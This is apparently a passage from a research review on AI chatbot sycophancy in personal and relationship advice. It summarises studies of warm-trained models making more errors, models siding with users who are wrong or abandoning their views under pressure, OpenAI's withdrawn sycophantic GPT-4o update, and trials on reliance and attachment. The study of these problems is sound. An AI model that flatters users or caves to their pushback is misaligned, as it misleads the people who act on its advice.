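| Sequences the chatbot offered | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to choose had much the same effect as a chatbot set up to confirm people's guesses. Players became a little more confident, and very few found the rule. The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery. The researchers had predicted that more players would find the rule with contradicting sequences than with confirming ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The much larger, fivefold difference between random sequences and ordinary GPT-5.1 came from an exploratory comparison. More people also dropped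 out of the random version, though probably not enough to explain a difference that large.

A fifth version praised players enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences. Of the players who used it, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with ordinary GPT-5.1. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the praise, as agreement mattered more than tone in the disputes.

A number puzzle has a correct answer, and nobody's pride depends on it. People may hold on to their view of a quarrel more firmly than to a guess about even numbers, which would make it harder for a chatbot to change. But they also have more reason to welcome support for it. Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker or stronger for beliefs that people care about.

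### Rates in newer models

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old, and developers have since worked on the problem. The most relevant company figures come from Anthropic, which applied an automatic classifier to its sample of conversations from March and April 2026. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations where people wanted personal guidance and 25% of those about relationships. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%.

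Anthropic links the high sycophancy rate in relationship conversations partly to pushback from users. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all guidance conversations, the sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. People who object to Claude's first answer often add details from their own side of the story, so some of Claude's changes of position may have been reasonable given what it had been told.

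The 25% and 51% rates aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. Every poster in the Reddit test had lost the vote, while Anthropic counted all relationship conversations, including those in which the user had done nothing wrong or only wanted ideas for a first date. If half of the conversations gave Claude a reason to disagree with the user, an overall rate of 25% would mean it failed in about half of those. Nobody has published the true proportion, so it's hard to say how much of the apparent improvement is real.

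Anthropic also compared successive models on a deliberately hard test. Newer versions of Claude continued real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, treating the earlier replies as their own. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Claude Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, wavered once the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

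The improvement is encouraging, although Anthropic was testing its own product and used another Claude model as the judge. Staff checked only a small part of the grading by hand. The test conversations may not be typical, because they came from people who had chosen to send feedback.

In *Sweet Talkers*, independent researchers Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,400 requests for romantic advice on five themes and put them to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The grammatical form of a request, which they had expected to affect sycophancy, made no consistent difference on its own. But over successive turns, both models became more likely to accept the user's account of the situation and to take the user's side morally, though the increase in moral sycophancy was much smaller for Gemini 3 Flash. A test that collects a single verdict, like the Reddit one, would miss this drift.

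Researchers often test models through a programming interface, while most people use an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* finds that the two can produce different levels of social sycophancy, so rates from a laboratory test may be too high or too low for the app.

A low rate of sycophancy doesn't guarantee good advice. A chatbot that criticised everyone would have a sycophancy rate of zero, but its verdicts would be as uninformative as if it always agreed. For this reason, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which tests a training method for reducing sycophancy, also reports how often its models were too critical.

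## How training a model to be warm changes what it says

In the dispute experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot's verdict changed how right people felt, while its tone made no detectable difference. The researchers chose the replies, so they could vary verdict and tone independently. A company that wants a friendlier chatbot usually has to train one, and the training may change its verdicts as well as its tone. The chatbot might then tell the user who skipped the wedding that they did nothing wrong, only because the company wanted it to sound kinder.

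Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made more factual mistakes than the originals and agreed more often with users who were wrong. According to a rebuttal from October 2026, much of this decline came from the training data rather than the warmth. Existing experiments only partly settle the disagreement.

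### Making five models warmer

The researchers took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection called ShareGPT. They balanced the sample across requests such as facts, advice, code and creative writing, so that the models wouldn't learn to be warm on only one kind of task. GPT-4o then rewrote each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep all the factual content but write like the user's closest friend, offering reassurance, validating the user's feelings and using an inclusive "we". The researchers compared 50 of the new replies with the originals by hand.

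They then fine-tuned five models from 2024, meaning they trained the finished models further, on the rewritten conversations. The models were Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

The researchers measured warmth by using GPT-2, a much older model, to estimate whether a text was more likely to follow a phrase like "My friend said" or one like "The stranger said". Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

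### How many more mistakes they made

The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical exam questions reworded as questions about a relative, and conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

Training models to be warm raised their error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The researchers' main estimate, which adjusts for differences between tasks and models, is an increase of 7.43 points. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* describes how two versions of a model answered when asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together"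 and presented the escape as a serious possibility.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the chatbot narrowed the gap to 5.2 points.

When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. This gap includes errors that the warm models would have made without the stated belief. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), puts the gap at 7.6 points for the same mix of messages without a stated belief. So only about 3.4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user's mistake.

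The study's abstract and the university's announcement give a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, but all these averages fall in the lower half of that range or below it. The breakdown by model and type of message in the earlier version shows why. The table shows how many percentage points higher each warm model's error rate was than its original's, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sad user | Sad user with false belief |
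|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |

The gap reached 10 points in only about a third of the study's 90 combinations of model and message type, so the headline range describes the worse cases, which came mostly from two of the five models. In a summary for their institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) call the warm chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which could mean percentage points or a relative fall. The largest gap was for Qwen-32b, whose accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or more than a third in relative terms.

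The effect of users' sadness also varied by model. It widened the gap for both Llama models and Qwen-32b but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, so it doesn't follow that every warm chatbot becomes less reliable when its user is unhappy.

### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style it is supposed to teach, so the researchers ran four checks.

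The warm models did about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and a set of school maths problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. These results make it unlikely that the larger models had simply become less capable, or that the training had weakened their safeguards.

The researchers left most refusals out of the error rates, which is a smaller complication. The two original Llama models declined about 5% of the medical questions and their warm versions declined hardly any, so the warm versions may have attempted some hard questions that the originals skipped. That could explain at most a few percentage points of the gap in medical error rates, and only for the Llama models.

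Adjusting for reply length, another possible explanation, only reduced the main estimate from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm replies averaged 734 characters and the original ones 877, and a shorter answer has less room for the correct information.

In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with replies in a concise, emotionally neutral style. Depending on the model and type of message, the error rates of these "cold" versions ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This rules out the explanation that any fine-tuning on these conversations makes these models less accurate.

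Comparing warm training with cold training doesn't completely isolate the effect of warmth, because the cold replies were also more direct. In the earlier version of the study, cold training made Llama-70b about 7 points more accurate on plain questions, so it was not a neutral comparison. Training on the original, unrewritten replies would have been a useful third condition.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the loss of accuracy was specific to fine-tuning by giving three models standing instructions to be warm instead. The effects were weaker and less consistent. Qwen-32b's accuracy fell by 4 points on plain questions and 10 points with sad users who held false beliefs. Llama-70b's fell by about 4 points with those users but rose by more than 4 on plain questions. So instructions can produce a similar trade-off, though they don't always.

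### Why warmth might reduce accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate warmth with agreement from human writing. People who want to be kind often soften bad news, tell white lies or avoid contradicting each other, so warm language and agreement tend to occur together in the text that models learn from. Training a model to be warmer could therefore also make it agree with users more. The researchers also mention the possibility that people who rated replies during earlier training preferred warmth to correctness.

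The first explanation fits the results for false beliefs better than those for plain questions. Someone who asks where Yves Saint Laurent was born hasn't said anything to contradict, yet the warm models also made more errors on questions like that, so some of the extra errors probably have another cause. The rewriting instructions may also matter, because they called for validation and reassurance, which are close to agreement. A chatbot trained only to be friendly and informal might not change as much.

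A direct test would be to train a model on replies that are warm but disagree with the user. In the wedding example, such a reply might be "I can hear how torn you were, and I still think a week's notice was unfair to her." If warm models agree more because warmth and agreement occur together in human text, training on enough of these replies should produce a warm model that agrees no more than the original. Ibrahim and colleagues propose something similar, with skilled therapists as a possible source of examples.

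Some indirect support comes from research on Claude, in which researchers found patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts and then strengthened or weakened them. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions*, activating the patterns for "happy", "loving" and "calm" led to sycophancy. *The geometry of yes*, an article about the same research, adds that suppressing such positive patterns reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. This suggests that warmth and agreement partly share a mechanism in that model. The research doesn't show that the model learned the connection from polite human writing, or that different training couldn't weaken it.

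### Whether the training data was to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, made the missing comparison by fine-tuning three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies from 15,870 ShareGPT conversations or warm rewrites of those replies. They used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues.

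Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by 7 points on common misconceptions, 7 on general knowledge and 5 on medicine after training on the original replies, and by 6, 7 and 5 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between the training data, which is long casual conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single factual questions.

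This seriously challenges the idea that warmth alone causes the errors, but it doesn't explain why cold training on the same kind of conversations left larger models unharmed. The difference in size may partly explain this, because small models seem to lose general ability more easily, as Llama-8b did in the Oxford study. Shi and colleagues also used much more data. Their tests of misconceptions and medicine were multiple-choice, which gives a model little opportunity to soften its answer, whereas the Oxford models answered in their own words. Settling the question would require training the larger models on unrewritten replies and letting them answer freely.

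The rebuttal provides even less evidence about sycophancy, because its three models chose the answer that suited the user about 95% of the time on the sycophancy test before any extra training. Training them to be warm could hardly have raised that rate.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. This time, warm training caused little loss of factual accuracy, which supports their argument about mismatched data. But all three warm models scored lower, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. That test had only 125 items, so the smaller drops could be partly due to chance. Still, a tendency to abandon a stated view under pressure is particularly worrying in an adviser on personal disputes.

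The researchers also trained versions whose tone depended on the topic: warm for emotional support, firm when correcting users and direct for maths. These did better than the uniformly warm versions on the belief test, though two of the three still scored lower than the original models. The approach would be harder to apply to the wedding question, which calls for comfort and correction in the same reply. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real questions often mix such needs.

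Another of their experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a score for each reply it writes and becomes more likely to write replies that score well. When the score mainly rewarded empathy, the model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and sticking to its stated beliefs. This was one training run on one small model, but it is closer to how companies train their models than fine-tuning alone is.

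### From factual questions to personal advice

Requests for personal advice, unlike the Oxford test questions, often have no agreed answer. Warmth could therefore have a larger effect, because no firm fact constrains the model's answer, or a smaller one, because there is often something true and kind to say on both sides. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that their warm models also gave users unwarranted affirmation more often in personal situations. The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as affirmation, because "it makes sense that you felt torn" validates a feeling without approving of the decision.

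*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests that distinction. Another model plays a user who sends five messages and pushes for the reply they want. An automated judge then gives the conversation two scores. One measures sycophancy, including whether the chatbot drops a well-founded view just because the user insists. The other measures whether the chatbot acknowledges what the user has shared without exaggerating or dismissing it. Some of the 500 scenarios are about partners, family and friends.

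The researchers tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant scenarios, but seven of the eight rarely ignored or misrepresented users' feelings. Both kinds of failure were most common in conversations about family and friends. The rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured versions that one of the tested models had failed.

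Instructions to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy, but often made the models cold. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, but the rate at which it failed to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 42%. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote instructions that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tried them on four models. Gemini's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 25%, GPT-6-Astra's fell from 27% to 8%, and none of the four models became colder.

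So warmth and agreement are still connected in recent models, but the connection can be changed. The researchers tuned the successful instructions against their own scoring rules, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. The experiment also changed only the instructions, so it didn't directly test whether training current models to be warmer would make them agree more. Among the older models in the Oxford study, GPT-4o started out the most accurate and lost fairly little accuracy, which is weak evidence that more capable models would lose less.

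### What developers do

Companies usually do more than train a finished model on warm replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o by first fine-tuning it on good replies written by people or other models, then using reinforcement learning with several scores for things like correctness, safety and whether users liked the reply. A developer can therefore reward candour and warmth together, which the Oxford researchers didn't attempt.

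But the same process can go wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination of this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add such tests.

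Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as a real-world case of the trade-off they found. It fits their second explanation, that people reward agreeable replies, better than the idea that a warm style itself makes a model more agreeable. OpenAI was training for approval, which can make a model both friendlier and more agreeable without either trait causing the other. OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a main focus of its safety work.

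Anthropic sees a similar tension in its own models. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* quotes the company as saying that Claude has more trouble staying neutral when users push back, partly because it "is trained to be helpful and empathetic". An unofficial summary of a 2025 Anthropic post, *Protecting well being of users*, describes a test in which newer models took over older conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of them, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. According to the summary, Anthropic attributed these results to a trade-off between warmth and reducing sycophancy.

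Anthropic added made-up relationship conversations, designed to provoke uncritical support, to the training data for Claude Opus 4.7. Sycophancy then fell on relationship guidance and on other topics. This suggests that developers can train against unwarranted agreement directly. But a lower sycophancy rate doesn't show whether a model stayed warm, since Gemini's rate also fell when accuracy-first instructions made it cold.

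## Whether people follow the advice, and what repeated use does

Most of the experiments on tone and agreement ended within minutes of the conversation. Longer trials suggest that many people do act on a chatbot's advice on personal matters, and that a more human-like chatbot makes them more attached to it and slightly more reliant on it. The two largest trials found no lasting benefit to people's well-being.

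### Following advice after one conversation

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a personal problem, and a ninth chatted about hobbies. In the eight advice groups, the researchers varied how much the chatbot's instructions emphasised safety, whether they called for specific or general advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up two to three weeks later.

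In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Most people in the hobby group reported acting on something the chatbot had suggested even without a problem to solve, so the gap of 16 percentage points may be more informative than the 75.6% alone. When the researchers sorted conversations by topic, 70.5% of people who discussed relationships had followed the advice, close to the figure for health (73.0%) and somewhat above that for careers (64.8%). All three are below the overall 75.6%, so they must have been calculated from a different base.

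Giving the chatbot personal details about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. These details included their age and other background, their questionnaire answers and what they had written about the problem. The chatbot didn't give more advice when it had these details, so the increase most likely came from suggestions that fitted the person better. The effect is small, but a chatbot that stores months of conversations would have many more details to draw on.

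GPT-4o graded the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential, how hard to undo and how time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people followed the advice even in the highest categories. The estimated trend was slightly downward as the stakes rose, but it was not statistically significant. Its margin of error only just included zero, so a modest decline is quite possible. The severity of the problem did make a difference. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems and least likely on the most severe ones, where 62% still did.

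Luettgau and colleagues see this as a possible sign of miscalibration, but advice on leaving a partner could be as sound as advice on going to bed earlier. The bigger concern is that a mistake about leaving a partner does more harm, so people should check that advice more carefully, and the study didn't measure whether they did.

Following the advice didn't seem to make people feel much better. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. One explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and start to feel better.

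### Flattery and self-reports

The trial didn't vary the chatbot's warmth, so its evidence on human-like cues is indirect. GPT-4o graded the transcripts for five forms of sycophancy, and the combined score didn't significantly predict whether people followed the advice. However, two of the published intervals seem to have been swapped. The estimate for sycophancy is 0.30, which is outside its interval of −0.05 to 0.13, while the estimate for how actively users engaged is 0.04, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.64. If they were swapped, the sycophancy result only narrowly missed significance.

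The researchers then looked at the five forms separately, which they hadn't planned to do. People followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them or seemed to be seeking their approval. This doesn't show that flattery caused them to act, because users help shape what a chatbot says. Suppose the user who skipped the wedding says they will phone their friend tonight. The chatbot calls this brave, and the user phones. The compliment and the call could both come from a decision the user had already made.

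Self-reports may also be inaccurate, because participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Those who said they followed the advice might also have done the same thing without it, such as getting more exercise. People were more likely to say they followed advice they had found surprising, which is weak evidence against this last explanation, but they may also have remembered surprising advice better.

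A better test would vary the chatbot's empathy and record what people do, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) did with exercise coaching over WhatsApp in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*. Over six weeks, each participant used three versions of a coach: one instructed not to be empathetic, an ordinary one, and one that responded to remarks like "I could have done better" as a health professional might. Participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the unempathetic one as more engaging and useful. Yet their intention to follow the advice rose faster with the most empathetic coach, and their daily steps increased more, on average, with the more empathetic versions. The study had only 13 participants, so these results are weak evidence and need testing in a larger study.

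### A dial for relationship-seeking

In a much larger experiment, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) varied a chatbot's human-like behaviour by degrees. Their "relationship-seeking" chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences, told users more about itself over time and expressed interest in the relationship. The "relationship-avoiding" one was formal and impersonal.

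They controlled this with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer before it chooses each word. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer, which shifts the model's replies towards some trait without any written instruction. If *a* stands for the original activations and *v* for the vector, the later layers of the model receive

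*a* + λ*v*

Kirk and colleagues set the multiplier λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it gets one full copy of the vector, and at −1 the vector is subtracted, which makes the model colder than usual.

To find the vector, they trained it on 15,896 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply (*r*₊) and a relationship-avoiding reply (*r*₋) to the same message. Let *p* be the probability that the ordinary model gives a reply, and *p*′ the probability once the vector has been added (*d* = 1) or subtracted (*d* = −1). Training adjusted the vector to raise this quantity:

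*d* × { log [*p*′(*r*₊) ÷ *p*(*r*₊)] − log [*p*′(*r*₋) ÷ *p*(*r*₋)] }

When *d* is 1, the quantity is large if adding the vector makes the friendly reply more likely and the distant reply less likely. When *d* is −1, it is large if subtracting the vector does the opposite. Training on both values of *d* gives a single vector that makes replies friendlier when added and more distant when subtracted.

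Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can override them. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. A check with 297 people found that they noticed the intended changes and that the replies stayed coherent.

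Turning up the dial also raised the model's average score on tests of sycophancy, from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, but their friendlier chatbots were presumably also more agreeable. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same problem when they trained models to be warm, and it means the trials can't separate the effect of human-like cues from that of agreement.

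### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In the main trial, 1,996 UK adults talked with a steered version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the five settings, to either personal topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

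The table shows how much higher ratings were for the two relationship-seeking settings than for the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome in the month-long trial | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Reliance | 2.7 |
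| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |

Kirk and colleagues' closest measure of trust was reliance, since they didn't ask people directly how much they trusted the chatbot. The reliance score combined whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions with whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. The friendlier settings raised reliance by less than three points, one of the smallest significant effects in the table. They had a much larger effect on what people thought the chatbot was. This resembles the shorter experiments, where cues made a chatbot seem more human without raising trust much.

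The topic of conversation had a bigger influence. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Some of the gap comes from the question itself, since a debate about taxes gives people little advice to act on, but the growth over the month is harder to explain that way.

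A memory of earlier conversations had little effect on attachment, even though personal details increased advice-following in the UK advice trial. Memory may have made little difference because a friendly manner can itself make people feel known. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised than the others did.

Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship were all highest when relationship-seeking was set to 0.5, and lower at 1. The researchers fitted a cubic curve to these results. For likeability, the linear term was positive and the squared and cubed terms were negative, so the curve rises at first and then falls as the setting approaches 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off by too much displayed emotion, or by a program that claims to have had life experiences. Because the study used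 only five settings, the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased over time. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, which is friendlier than the unsteered Llama and not far below the most appealing setting. Developers who make such models somewhat friendlier may therefore still increase attachment.

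### Liking it less and missing it more

In the first session, people found the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder, more formal ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only four points. It narrowed partly because people got bored with the friendly versions and partly because they came to like the formal ones more. Ratings of helpfulness didn't show the same change. A single-session experiment would have overestimated how much people like a friendly chatbot, and companies that train their models on users' first reactions may make the same mistake.

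People felt sadder at the end of each week's conversations as the month went on, and their sadness rose faster with the friendlier settings. Most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, they could spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had only one session, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. Relationship-seeking settings didn't produce more goodbyes overall than relationship-avoiding ones, because people with the coldest version also said goodbye quite often. Saying goodbye made 16% of them feel worse about the chatbot.

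Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking and wanting something. They found that 23% of participants liked their chatbot less over the month but became sadder when conversations ended, which they call a signal of dependency. They estimate that relationship-seeking chatbots caused this pattern in one extra person for every 23 who used one, or one in every 11 if the conversations were also personal.

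The label seems too strong for what the study measured. It measured "wanting" with a single question about sadness and sorted people only by the direction of their trends, so someone who became very slightly sadder and very slightly more bored would count. A person can also be a bit sad at the end of a holiday they had stopped enjoying. The comparison between groups is more informative than the 23%, since the same rough measure applied to everyone.

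A month of relationship-seeking behavior by the chatbot had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health, with estimates very close to zero. It improved their mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank with repetition. People who discussed personal topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, but they were no worse off than people who had a single session. The researchers therefore suggest that the personal conversations took up time without doing harm.

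The participants also discussed moral dilemmas with their chatbot each week. Those conversations could show whether a relationship-seeking manner makes moral advice more persuasive, but Kirk and colleagues are reporting those results separately.

### Turning to the chatbot instead of a friend

In the relationship-seeking trial, people may have become attached to the chatbot's manner or to its agreement with them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how much a chatbot agreed with people and gave every version the same instructions about tone. The trial had 1,364 participants, all American adults, in four groups. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations over three weeks with a chatbot that supported their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The fourth group had no chatbot. The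 conversations were mostly about something unwise or unkind that the person had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

People were generally still more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the chatbot. But this gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, among people who used the agreeing chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the agreeing chatbot also intended more strongly to follow its advice. Intentions are weaker evidence than actions, although in the UK trial people who intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report having done so.

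People seemed to prefer the agreeing chatbot because they felt understood, not because they felt more certain. Those who used it felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent as much time with others as before. None of this depended noticeably on how much they had trusted AI advice at the start.

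This is fairly good evidence that agreement increases reliance over time, but the researchers may not have kept tone as constant as they intended. They used a second step to remove any validating or affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies. That step might well have also removed sentences like "it makes sense that you felt torn", which would have made the neutral chatbot colder as well as less agreeable.

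Cheng and colleagues found earlier that a chatbot's agreement made people less willing to repair a relationship, but they compared it with outright criticism. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared agreement with neutrality in a one-session study, agreement didn't make people blame the other person more.

Ordinary chatbots can also shift whom people turn to. In a trial with OpenAI, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Interest in AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned to personal topics but hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal topics.

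The researchers assigned the topics at random, so personal conversation itself probably caused much of the difference. This conclusion is a little less certain because the analysis included fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and because the group with personal topics was 11 points keener on AI at the start, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The analysis did adjust for people's initial preferences.

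People whose ChatGPT more often validated their feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. This part of the study was correlational, so these cues may not have caused the preference. Users who shared their problems and asked for support also shifted towards preferring AI, and a chatbot naturally shows more empathy to someone who is describing a problem.

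*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same trial, links trust to emotional dependence, meaning distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. People were more dependent at the end of the trial if they trusted the chatbot more, used it for longer each day or thought it shared their emotions. People who thought it recognised and cared about their feelings socialised slightly more than others. This contrast between sharing feelings and recognising them faintly resembles the difference between affective and cognitive empathy in the Los Angeles experiment, but the researchers tested many such links and present these only as hypotheses. Dependence was low for most people, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

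Dependence may look different among people who use companion chatbots. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes conversations in which users came to depend on these chatbots for advice after repeatedly receiving support. One user was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Cases like this show how trust and dependence can grow together, but not how often they do. Loneliness could also come first and lead a person both to use the chatbot and to trust it.

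### Whether the advice deserves the trust

It may be fine that three quarters of people follow a chatbot's advice if the advice is good. One way to judge it is against the advice people would otherwise get. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and collected four replies to each: the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The judges were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors, personal trainers and human resources staff. They didn't know who had written each reply.

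The judges preferred both models' advice to the best human comments, even though they recognised the AI replies as AI more often than the human ones. They rated the models' advice as more effective, clearer, more supportive and better tailored to the person, and the models' lead grew when the judges considered which advice would do the most good over several months. GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5, a newer and more capable model, on nearly everything except sycophancy.

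Some of the models' advantage may have come from presentation. In a second study, 49 similar judges compared edited versions of the replies. Top Reddit comments that an AI had improved and expanded, from about 113 words to 317, came first for overall quality, ahead of edited GPT-4o advice. Comments in which the AI made only the changes suggested by the first judges stayed at about 120 words and came last. Longer, better organised advice may be more useful, but it can also just look more thorough.

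The comparison has other limits as a test of personal advice. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may not technically be experts, and nobody checked whether the advice worked. Reddit commenters are strangers, whereas a friend might know that the person asking has already tried the same plan. Self-discipline is also easier to advise on than a quarrel, because it rarely involves another person whose side the adviser hasn't heard.

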